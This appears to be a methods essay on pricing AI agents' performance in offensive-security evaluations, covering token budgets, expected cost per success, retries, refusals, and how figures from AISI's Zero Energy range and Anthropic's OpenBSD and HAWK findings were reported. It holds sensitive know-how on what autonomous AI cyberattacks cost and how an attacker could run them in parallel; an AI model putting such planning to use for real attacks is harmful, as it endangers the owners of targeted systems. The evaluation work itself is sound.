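No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. Running an Opus model for 100 million tokens costs about $85, so 30 million tokens would cost about $25, and an evaluator who limited each run to $20 would probably never see a success.

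In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 runs, and the average number of completed steps was still rising at 100 million tokens. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Both Mythos Preview versions appeared under the same name, so a reader could easily credit the improvement to a larger budget or a better scaffold.

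Some of the curves for this range are also based on different sets of runs at different points. AISI ran Opus 4.5 fifteen times up to 10 million tokens but only five times up to 100 million. A bend in the model's curve around 10 million could just mean that the five longer runs were unusually good or bad.

### Applying a lower limit to finished runs

An evaluator with detailed logs can find out how a model would have scored with a smaller budget without paying for new runs. Kassianik and colleagues did this with their Cybench results. They used the logs to add up each run's spending call by call, and marked the run as failed if it had spent more than $0.80 before finishing.

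| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved in the full run | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 points (10.3 to 29.1) |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 points (4.3 to 17.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 points (0.0 to 6.0) |

Both columns come from the same runs, so random variation between sets of runs can't explain the difference. The gains mean that Opus 4.8 often needed more than $0.80, while GPT-5.5 had usually finished before spending that much. A limit that barely lowers a model's score on one kind of work can lower it much more on another. On the log investigations, measured the same way, GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points beyond $0.80, while Opus 4.8 gained only 2.6.

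The method can only assess spending limits lower than the one the runs used. DeepSeek V4-Pro showed no gain beyond $0.80 on Cybench, but its runs had a limit of $0.75, so there were no data above $0.80.

A more basic problem is that the agents weren't told they had a dollar limit, so their results may be a poor guide to how they would perform if they were told. An agent told it had $0.80 might try the most promising approach first and skip a long search, or it might give up too early. METR recommends telling agents their budget and how the evaluator will score them, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

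Evaluators could check the replay by doing a second set of runs with a real $0.80 limit and telling the agents about it. If the scores matched, they could use replays, which are cheaper, with more confidence. Until then, a replay is good evidence of how quickly an agent solved its tasks, but weaker evidence of how well it could do on a tight budget.

### One long run or several short ones

A budget of 100 million tokens allows one run of 100 million or ten runs of 10 million. Short runs give the model a fresh start if it has gone down a dead end, and they involve less re-reading of earlier turns. Without compaction, the ten short runs contain about three times as many turns in total as the one long run.

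If short runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Ten short runs therefore match a long run that succeeds 30% of the time if each has a success rate of about 3.5%.

On The Last Ones, even 3.5% is too high an estimate. No tested model finished the task on less than 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 10 million each would probably all fail. Adding more short runs wouldn't help, because each would still stop before the task's minimum length.

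McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on their five non-cyber benchmarks by splitting each benchmark's token limit among ten runs and counting a task as solved if any run solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

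On average, the short runs did better on every benchmark, but their advantage depended on the total budget. They overtook a single long run at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models benefited less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

Counting the best of ten runs assumes that someone can tell which one succeeded. This is easy for a capture-the-flag task, but picking the best of ten answers to a medical question may be as hard as answering it. The HealthBench figures are therefore probably less useful in practice than the TerminalBench figures, even though the gain on HealthBench looks much larger.

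### When a plateau is real

A flat curve is weak evidence if only a few runs could have made it rise. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the slope at the end of each curve as

*g* = (*s*(*B*) − *s*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where *B* is the largest budget tested and *g* is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treated a curve as flat if *g* was below 1, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

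With five runs on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, each success adds 0.28 percentage points to the score. The curve would be labeled "flat" if there were one success in the second half of the budget and "rising" if there were two. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per curve, one late success is enough for a "rising" label. The threshold is a reasonable convention, but evaluators shouldn't rely much on a label that one run can change, especially to justify stopping.

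It also helps to check why the runs ended. Without feedback, at least 92% of the runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro stopped because the model kept giving equivalent answers, so very few reached the token limit. Those curves flattened partly because of this stopping rule, and a different scaffold might have prompted the model to try something new. In the clearest example, HealthBench, more tokens in one run hardly helped, but ten separate runs raised the success rate by 28 points.

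Even a real plateau can mean either that a model is stuck or that it has little left to gain. On The Last Ones, results for Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview both levelled off before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been stuck, while Mythos Preview was completing most of the steps and had less left to gain. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, which left it no room to improve on that task.

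An evaluator should call a plateau real only if they can show that the curve stayed flat over at least a doubling of the budget, that there were enough runs for one or two more successes not to change the result, and that no other limit was stopping the runs. Fresh attempts and a second scaffold should also make little difference. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the hardest task a model can solve levels off as the budget grows. It is also looking for ways to predict the results of large budgets from cheaper runs, which would help most on the longest tasks because they cost the most to test properly.

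## Calculating the cost of one success

The expected cost per success is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successful runs. It estimates what someone would spend on average if they kept retrying a task until they succeeded. Irregular proposed it as a metric for AI evaluations in December 2025, and AISI has since used it to study token budgets.

### Deriving the formula

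Suppose each run costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier runs. The first success comes on run *k* with probability (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) × *p*, and the average value of *k* is 1/*p*. The expected spending is therefore

*c* × 1/*p* = *c*/*p*

For example, a task with a 5% success rate takes 20 runs on average, so at $4 per run a success should cost about $80.

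An evaluator can estimate *c* and *p* from a set of runs. If *N* runs cost *T* dollars in total and *S* of them succeed, then *c* is about *T*/*N* and *p* is about *S*/*N*. So *c*/*p* is about *T*/*S*, the ratio in the definition.

It can help to separate the successful run from the failures before it. If a successful run costs *s* on average and a failed run costs *f*, then

*c*/*p* = *s* + *f* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

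At a 50% success rate, there is on average one failure for each success. At 1% there are 99, so the cost of the successful run hardly affects the total cost per success.

The same formula appeared earlier in general research on language models. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) defined a model's "cost-of-pass" on a problem as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability of a correct answer. To estimate it, they recommend running the model several times on the same problem with the same settings, then dividing the average cost per attempt by the success rate.

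If a model never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass on that problem is infinite, and so is its average over any set that includes the problem. Erol and colleagues avoided this by estimating what a human expert would charge for each problem and using that price whenever it was lower than the model's cost-of-pass. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the average cost was $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini and $14.67 with GPT-4o mini, although GPT-4o mini was cheaper per token. Most of the $14.67 was presumably the expert's fee, because GPT-4o mini failed so often.

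### Two worked examples

Irregular published these results for one model on two of its cyber challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

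The last column is the cost per run divided by the success rate. The model succeeded more than twice as often on the network challenge as on the encryption challenge, but each success cost over four times as much because the runs were much more expensive. They were more expensive partly because Irregular allowed 1,000 turns per run on the network challenge and only 100 on the encryption challenge.

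The $7.15 in the table is the cost of a successful run on the network challenge, excluding the failed runs needed to get one. The formula above implies that failed runs cost about $41.60 each, so if the model succeeded once in 24 runs, that success cost about $964 in total, including $957 for the 23 failures. On the encryption challenge, failed runs cost about $3.83 each, only a dollar more than successful ones, but there were nearly 60 runs for each success.

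The expected cost is an average, and it isn't a safe budget. The number of runs needed for a probability *q* of at least one success is

*n* = ln(1 − *q*)/ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the examples of 29 runs for a 95% chance of success when *p* is 10%, and 149 runs when *p* is 2%. The averages are only 10 and 50.

On the encryption challenge, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after 41 runs, which would cost about $156. Spending the expected $224 would raise the chance to about 64%, and reaching 95% would take 175 runs, or about $670. When successes are rare, reaching a 95% chance always takes about three times the expected cost.

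### Leaving out the failures

Some researchers exclude failed runs from their average costs. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compares ways of connecting agents to tools on one software task, averages cost over completed runs only and reports completion rates and the cost of failure separately. The paper argues that a failed run delivers no work, so an average that includes both failed and successful runs describes neither.

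That's reasonable for working out what a finished job cost, but not for budgeting the next one. In the same paper, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run used 81,510. If the means are close to those medians, an agent that completes half its runs uses about 263,000 input tokens per success, over three times as many as the median completed run.

*AutoformBench* (2026) reports a similar gap in dollars. The benchmark tests whether models can translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Nine models made 3,069 runs for $125,606, and 61.8% of that money was spent on the 1,369 runs that failed. Dividing the total by the 1,700 successes gives about $74 per success, while the successful runs alone averaged $28.

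Irregular has not always reported the same measure of cost. Its *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more multi-stage attack scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts Sol's average cost per success at about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. For GPT-6 Astra, Irregular instead compared successful runs, which were substantially cheaper than Sol's, assuming the same token prices. Astra also succeeded more often, so its expected cost per success was probably lower too, but that depends on what its failed runs cost. None of the three reports gives a dollar amount.

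OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) does give amounts, from tests by Irregular of GPT-5.2-Codex:

| Type of challenge | Average success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | $5.90 |
| Simulated network attacks | 79% | $32.80 |
| Evading detection | 49% | $17.90 |

OpenAI defines the metric as total usage cost, including the cost of failed runs, divided by the number of successful runs. But it describes the amounts as costs "for solved challenges", so they may leave out money spent on challenges the model never solved.

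Another shortcut is to divide the median cost of a run by the success rate. *AIChipBench* (2026), a test of agents that design AI chips, notes that the result generally differs from the actual cost per success. In the MobileCybench tests, for example, using the median instead of the mean would understate the cost per success by about 22%. A few very long runs can account for much of a bill, and the median doesn't reflect how long they were.

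### Matching the costs to the successes

Even the correct formula gives a wrong answer if costs and successes come from different sets of runs. This seems to have happened in the Cybench results of Kassianik and colleagues. They ran most models three times on each of 39 puzzles. Their table lists 29.7 solved puzzles for Claude Opus 4.8, a total cost of $94.58 and a cost per solve of $3.18. The 29.7 is the average number solved in one pass through the set, but the $94.58 appears to cover all three passes.

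The limit of $2.10 per run suggests that the $94.58 total covers 117 runs rather than 39. Over 39 runs, the average would be $2.43, which is above the limit. Over 117 runs, it is $0.81. Charges from repeated runs are unlikely to explain the excess, because the paper's appendix lists only one log for this result. DeepSeek V4-Pro's costs show a similar discrepancy. Its $64.58 total would average $1.66 per run for a single pass, but its limit was $0.75.

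Opus 4.8 succeeded in about 89 of its 117 runs, so its expected cost per success is about $1.06, roughly a third of the published figure. The same recalculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Limit per run | Successful runs | Refused runs | Published cost per solve | Cost counting every success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 11 of 117 | 106 | $0.42 | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.80 | 89 of 117 | 0 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
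| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 110 of 117 | 7 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 93 of 117 | 10 | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 77 of 117 | 39 | $1.43 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $2.10 | 101 of 117 | 0 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 89 of 117 | 5 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.75 | 50 of 114 | 0 | $3.78 | $1.29 |

The last column is inferred from the published totals and success rates. The ranking stays the same because every figure falls by about the same factor, but the lower figures would matter to anyone comparing these costs with those from another evaluation, or with what an attacker could afford.

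### Refusals

GPT-5.6 Sol is cheapest in both cost columns because its refusals cost little. It succeeded in all 11 runs it didn't refuse, so the $0.14 applies only to those runs. Retrying a refused puzzle, even many times, would probably lead only to more refusals.

One remedy is to leave refused runs out of both the cost and the success rate, but this makes some models look almost perfect. By this measure, Terra succeeded in 77 of 78 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 110. Kassianik and colleagues identified refusals partly by searching a failed run's last message for phrases of apology or inability, so a model that tried, failed and apologized could have counted as refusing. It's probably safest to publish the number of refusals next to the cost and let readers decide whether the cost is meaningful.

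### How precise the figure is

A cost per success based on one or two successes is very uncertain. Irregular doesn't say how many runs its 4.16% success rate is based on, but one success in 24 runs would produce it. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 per run, the expected cost per success could be from about $190 to $38,000.

Two successes in 48 runs would produce the same 4.16%, but with a range of about $280 to $7,900. The width of the range depends mostly on the number of successes. When the success rate is low, the range runs from about a fifth of the estimate to 40 times the estimate with one success, and from half to twice the estimate with ten. With a hundred, the true cost is probably within about a quarter of the estimate. But ten successes on the network challenge would take about 240 runs and $9,600, which helps explain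 why evaluators settle for fewer.

These ranges assume that all the runs are independent attempts at one task. Repeated runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome, so 117 runs on 39 puzzles provide less information than 117 runs on separate puzzles. Kassianik and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole puzzles to calculate their intervals. For a set of Opus 4.8 runs with a 74.4% success rate, they got a range of 61.5% to 86.3%. Treating the runs as independent would have given about 66% to 82%.

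### When no run succeeds

When no run succeeds, the ratio's denominator is zero. Erol and colleagues treat the result as infinite, and *AIChipBench* treats it as undefined. Either is better than a blank, which a reader could mistake for a cost of zero, but the failed runs still contain some information about the cost.

If a task has success probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*, so after *n* failures the true success rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*. The cost per success is then probably at least

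*c* ÷ (3/*n*) = *nc*/3

which is a third of the total spending. In Irregular's earlier comparison, the task that remained unsolved after $10,000 probably costs more than about $3,300 per success, while the one abandoned after $2 probably costs more than 67 cents.

The approximation is too cautious for small numbers of runs. After five failures, the upper limit on *p* is 45%, not the 60% that the approximation gives. If each run cost $85, the cost per success would therefore be above $189, while the approximation gives a lower limit of $142, a third of the spending.

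This gives only a minimum cost. The true cost could be far higher, or the model might never succeed. Showing that a task costs more than $10,000 per success takes about $30,000 of failed runs, so evaluators can rarely afford to show that an attack is too expensive for a well-funded group.

The minimum also applies only to the setup that produced the failures. For example, an evaluator could spend a lot of money on 2.5-million-token runs of The Last Ones without learning what a success costs in longer runs. This limit is even clearer when a model refuses the task. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench runs, which cost $1.64 in total. The formula puts its cost per success above 55 cents, but that figure doesn't measure the model's ability to solve the puzzles.

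### Finding the cheapest budget

The token limit on each run affects both the spending and the number of successes. AISI expects the cost per success to be high at very low limits because few runs succeed. It expects the cost to fall as the limit rises, then rise again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has made a fatal error or got stuck. Tests by AISI and Irregular on difficult challenges produced curves with this shape.

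An evaluator can find the limit with the lowest cost per success from the same long runs that give the cost–success curve. For each limit, they add up what every run had used when it succeeded or reached the limit, then divide the total by the number of successes within that limit. They only need to check the limits at which a run succeeded. Between successes, the ratio rises because the total grows while the number of successes stays the same.

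The earlier example had ten runs of up to 50 million tokens, of which three succeeded, after 3, 8 and 40 million tokens.

| Limit per run | Successes | Tokens used by all ten runs | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1 | 30 million | 30 million |
| 8 million | 2 | 75 million | 37.5 million |
| 40 million | 3 | 331 million | 110 million |
| 50 million | 3 | 401 million | 134 million |

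Raising the limit from 3 million to 8 million adds 45 million tokens and one success. The average was 30 million tokens per success, so the extra success costs more than the average and pulls it up. A higher limit is only cheaper per success if the successes it adds cost less than the average so far. (The real calculation should use dollars, because the mix of cheap and expensive tokens changes as a run gets longer.)

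The 3-million limit looks best here because of a single quick success, which might not happen again. The network challenge has the same problem. If one of the 24 runs succeeded at a cost of $7.15, stopping every run at $7.15 would have cut the cost per success from $965 to at most $172. But nobody could have known that limit in advance, and the next success might cost $15. With enough data, an evaluator can avoid this bias by using half of the runs to choose the limit and the other half to calculate the cost.

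DeepSeek V4-Flash's Cybench results are a more reliable example because they include many successes. With a limit of $0.80 per run, each success cost about $0.34 on average. Raising the limit to $2.10 added 12 successes and $18.45 of spending, or $1.54 for each extra success, and raised the average cost per success to $0.48.

AISI seems too optimistic in suggesting that finding the lowest point can help evaluators estimate capability as fully as possible without overspending. At the cheaper limit, V4-Flash would have missed those 12 extra successes, which were evidence of what it could do. The cheapest limit is right for estimating what a sensible attacker would spend, but it can hide the hardest tasks a model can solve.

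### Averaging over different tasks

The *p* in *c*/*p* is the success rate on one task. Evaluators often use the average over a whole benchmark instead, which can be misleading when some tasks are much harder than others.

Suppose each attempt costs *c*, and the success rate is 90% on half the tasks and 10% on the other half. The average success rate is 50%, so the pooled cost per success is 2*c*. Retrying until success costs an average of about 1.1*c* on an easy task and 10*c* on a hard one, or about 5.6*c* per task across the whole set. The pooled figure is right for someone who tries each task once and moves on, but it is far too low for someone who has to solve them all.

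Most people would do something in between and retry a failed task a few times. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) calculates how this affects the cost per success. In the example above, 90% of the tasks left unsolved after the first attempt are hard. A second attempt raises the share of solved tasks from 50% to 59% and the spending per task from *c* to 1.5*c*, so the cost per success rises from 2*c* to about 2.5*c*. If every task had a 50% success rate, the second attempt would raise the share to 75% for the same spending, and the cost per success would stay at 2*c*.

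Huang then tested this on recorded runs, including GPT-5's four attempts at each of the 500 software bugs in the study by Bai and colleagues.

| Attempts allowed | Bugs fixed | Average cost per fix | Cost of each additional fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $1.32 | $10.14 |

Calculating *c*/*p* from the first attempts gives an expected cost of $0.70 for the next fix. The additional fixes from the fourth attempt each cost over 14 times as much on average. The overall average of $1.32 is also far below that cost, because it includes the easy bugs that GPT-5 fixed on the first try.

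These figures are for coding tasks. They come from averaging over different orders of existing runs, so fresh retries could cost more or less. The size of the effect also varies. In another set of coding results, covering 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings, four attempts typically cost 77% more per success than one. On customer-service tasks for airlines and telecom companies, the increase was 24%.

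Irregular's two examples avoid this problem because each covers a single challenge. A benchmark average covers many tasks, and the choice of tasks can change it a lot. *AutoformBench* includes 59 tasks that none of the nine models solved, and the attempts at them cost $29,921. Leaving those tasks out would lower the cost per success from $74 to $56 without any change in the models. Publishing the cost per success for each task, with a minimum for the unsolved ones, would be better than publishing a single average.

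### Other assumptions

The formula also assumes that every retry has the same chance of success. A model might repeat the same mistake, so retrying would help less than *c*/*p* suggests. Or an attacker might add notes from failed runs to the next prompt and succeed sooner. *AIChipBench* notes that the ratio describes the runs that happened, and that predicting the cost of future retries from it requires further assumptions about how they behave.

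Someone also has to recognize a success when it happens, and checking reports of flaws in real software costs money even when they are false alarms. If a share *r* of runs report a flaw and each report costs *k* to check, the expected cost per confirmed success is

(*c* + *rk*)/*p*

For example, suppose each run costs $10, 5% of runs find a real flaw, 40% report a flaw, whether real or not, and checking each report costs $50. Running the model costs $200 per success, and checking its reports raises the total to $600.

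Finally, failures have to cost nothing beyond the run itself, which isn't true for every attacker. Suppose each failed run has a probability *d* of alerting the defenders and ending the attack. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

*p*/(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

With a 1.7% success rate and a 2% chance of detection after each failure, the attacker would succeed only about 46% of the time, however much money they had.

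## Choosing and reporting the headline figure

A single experiment produces several cost figures, all of which can be true. Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten runs at a task, with a limit of $100 each. Four runs succeed, after spending $10, $30, $40 and $80, and the other six reach the limit without succeeding.

| Figure | Amount | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest successful run | $10 | What is the least a success has cost so far? |
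| Median successful run | $35 | What does a typical success cost, ignoring the failures? |
| Mean cost per run | $76 | How much should someone set aside for each further run? |
| Median of all runs | $100 | What does a typical attempt cost? |
| Expected cost per success | $190 | What would someone spend on average if they retried until it worked? |
| Whole campaign | $760 | What did the evaluator spend? |

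The largest figure is 76 times the smallest, so an author can make the capability look cheap or expensive without writing anything false.

The cheapest run is the least reliable of these figures, because it depends on how many runs the evaluator paid for. The cheapest of 12 runs falls, on average, at about the 8th percentile of possible costs, and the cheapest of 100 at about the 1st. More testing therefore tends to lower this figure even if the model hasn't changed. The campaign total rises with every run. Means and medians become more precise with more runs but don't tend to rise or fall much.

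### The Zero Energy results

AISI's Zero Energy range shows how much the choice of headline figure matters. The range imitates the network of a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

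| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

These prices apply only under the test conditions described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI later launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and only approved security users can use a more permissive version. A member of the public who tried the same thing would probably get refusals, and spending more wouldn't necessarily get around them.

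The range had automated security controls but no security team watching the network, so a model could work for 15 or 42 hours without anyone noticing its mistakes and shutting it out.

A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The $168 therefore leaves out at least part of the cost of getting in. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately, which should give a cost for each.

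Not every condition made the attack cheaper. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. The network was smaller than most corporate ones, which left less to explore but also fewer ways in.

### How the fastest run became the headline

Much of the press coverage led with the fastest run. Shanklin (2026) put that run's time in the headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Constantin did the same, gave the $50 in the opening paragraph and reported the medians only later. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* on the Russian site SecurityLab, gave the fastest run's time and cost in the summary line under the headline.

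Antipov's article opens by contrasting the five months of work on the network with the model's five hours. Thesis9 objects to comparing the time to build a test with the time to pass it, because the relevant comparison would be with human attackers. The five hours are also unrepresentative, since the median run took nearly three times as long. Thesis9 mentions the $50 in its first paragraph but later explains that it comes from the single best run.

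If a thirteenth run were like the other twelve, it would have a 1 in 13 chance of being the cheapest, so someone with $50 to spend should expect to fail. Setting a $50 budget for each run would also make the attack more expensive. If $50 was the lowest cost of any run, stopping all twelve at $50 would have produced one success for $600, which is over three times the median cost.

The five-hour figure is meaningful only for an attacker in a hurry, who could start twelve runs at once and stop them all when the first one succeeded. That could take about five hours, but the attacker would pay for all twelve runs up to that point, or roughly $600 to $700 at the hourly rates these runs imply. This assumes that twelve agents could work on one network without interfering with each other. An attacker can aim for a fast success or a cheap one, but can't plan on the headline combination of five hours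 and $50.

Headlines can also mislead by quoting the price of an unsuccessful run. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported AISI's per-run prices for The Last Ones, with the headline claim that this performance came "at a fraction of the cost". But the most striking price, $1.19, was for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was not the open-weight model that had matched Claude Opus 4.5.

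### From the median to the mean

The median is a much better headline than the best run, but anyone budgeting for many attacks, or many evaluations, needs the mean.

The best run and the median still set a minimum for the mean. With twelve runs, the median is halfway between the sixth and seventh lowest costs. If no run cost less than $50, the total is smallest when five runs cost $50 and the other seven cost $168. That comes to $1,426, or about $119 per run.

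The test dates set a rough upper limit on the mean cost. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so no run can have lasted more than 96 hours. The median cost divided by the median time is about $11 per hour, and at that rate a 96-hour run would cost about $1,050. Even if five of the twelve runs had been that long, the mean would be a little over $500. The true mean is probably far lower. In the MobileCybench tests, the mean was 27% above the median, and the same gap here would put the mean at about $214.

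Because all twelve runs succeeded, the mean cost per run is also the expected cost per success. The model may still fail sometimes, but twelve successes in twelve runs make a success rate below about 78% unlikely. At that rate, if failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, each success would cost 28% more than the mean run. For this model, uncertainty about the failure rate matters less than uncertainty about the mean cost.

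GPT-6 Astra's figures are slightly harder to interpret because an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short. The median cost of the eleven completed runs was $429, so at least six of them cost that much or more, and the mean was at least $234. If the interrupted run had already cost $429, including it would add $39 to the cost per success. It would be reasonable to leave that out when estimating what an attacker would spend, and to include it when planning another evaluation.

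GPT-5.6 Sol had no successful runs to price, though according to Thesis9, AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A table of median costs for successful runs has to leave Sol's row blank, which omits whatever AISI spent on testing it.

### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Every run on Zero Energy had the same task, and the evaluators knew what success would look like. But in a search for unknown flaws, nobody knows in advance what there is to find. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described such a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

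Anthropic's team used a simple scaffold. A model first rated each file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. The team then asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability, using separate runs for different files and starting with the most promising. Finally, another copy of the model checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

The most serious discovery was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000. The other runs produced several dozen more findings.

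Carlini and colleagues warned that the smaller number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody can know beforehand which run will succeed. Repeating the discovery for $50 would require knowing which file to look at, and finding that out was most of the work. The $50 figure leaves out that work, and this omission is central to the later dispute over small models that recognized the same flaw.

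The same totals give an average cost of less than $20 per run. If "several dozen" means between 36 and 60, the average cost per finding was at most about $330 to $540, although the findings varied in importance. The main flaw cost $20,000 to find if the other 999 runs count as failures, and $50 if they don't.

Counting them as failures gives $20,000 per critical flaw. That is the right order of magnitude for what Anthropic spent but a poor forecast. With only one success, the 95% range for the expected cost is about $4,000 to $800,000. The team also didn't set out to find this particular flaw. They named it as the main result because it was the most serious one they found, and a different search would have had its own most serious result.

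The usual formula for expected cost per success is also a poor fit for this search because it assumes repeated attempts at one task, while these runs examined different files. The cost depends on both how many files there are to search and how often a run on the right file finds the flaw.

Suppose the flaw is in one of 1,000 files and each run on a file costs $20. If a run on the right file always finds the flaw, searching the files in random order costs about $10,000 on average and never more than $20,000. If it finds the flaw only one time in five, the search needs several passes through the files and costs about $90,000 on average. A good ranking of the files would reduce both amounts. A single successful search doesn't show which case applies, but rerunning the model 20 times on the right file would, for $400.

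In the same post, Carlini and colleagues report only the total cost of searching FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. Several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000 and found several important flaws, including one that was 16 years old. Because they didn't single out the cost of a successful run, there was no figure like the earlier $50 to take out of context.

Both totals appear to cover the model's runs but not the work people did. Anthropic sends the most serious findings to professional reviewers before it reports them to a project's maintainers. At the time of the post, contractors had checked 198 reports from its wider search and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. A memory-error detector confirmed the FFmpeg crashes automatically, and the team had seen no false alarms. Flaws that no such tool can confirm would need more human checking, which could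 easily cost more than a $20 run.

### One campaign against HAWK

Some results come from a single campaign. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

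That is about $1,700 an hour, roughly 150 times the rate on Zero Energy. Mythos Preview may have been more expensive per token, but a gap that large probably means many copies of it were working at once. If so, the 60 hours measure how long the campaign lasted, not how much work the model did.

The $100,000 is the total for one successful campaign, and a single success is compatible with almost any success rate. If the true rate for campaigns like this were 5%, a break would cost $2 million on average. To estimate the rate, we would need results from comparable schemes attacked in the same way, including those that were not broken. For example, if five campaigns cost $100,000 each and broke only one scheme, the cost would be $500,000 per broken scheme.

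However, a success rate matters less here than it does for Zero Energy, because Anthropic has published the attack on HAWK and nobody has to find it again. The campaign total is the natural headline figure for a discovery like this, as long as it comes with a description of what else the team tried. An attacker who breaks into one company's network still has to pay to break into the next one, so the expected cost per success is more useful for tasks that an attacker would repeat.

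The OpenBSD case falls in between. The old flaw only had to be found once, but the method can be reused on other software, and someone planning to do that would want to know the cost per serious flaw across many projects.

### What developers publish

Developers have only occasionally published costs in system cards, and in different forms. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave costs for CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws in real software. OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5.2-Codex gave average costs per success on Irregular's challenges, so readers can't compare the two sets of costs directly.

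For GPT-6 Astra, the launch summary deals with capability and not with what it costs to use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The summary gives no price for doing so. The only cost it mentions is the "significant compute cost" of monitoring the model for misbehavior. (OpenAI publishes the details of its tests in a separate, full system card.)

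Leaving price out of the definition has some advantages, since prices change quickly and a model shouldn't lose its rating because OpenAI raised them. But the definition would treat a $168 attack and a $2 million attack alike, even though far more people could afford the first. AISI concluded that its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating. The rating doesn't reflect cost, but the medians show that money would hardly have been an obstacle under the test's conditions.

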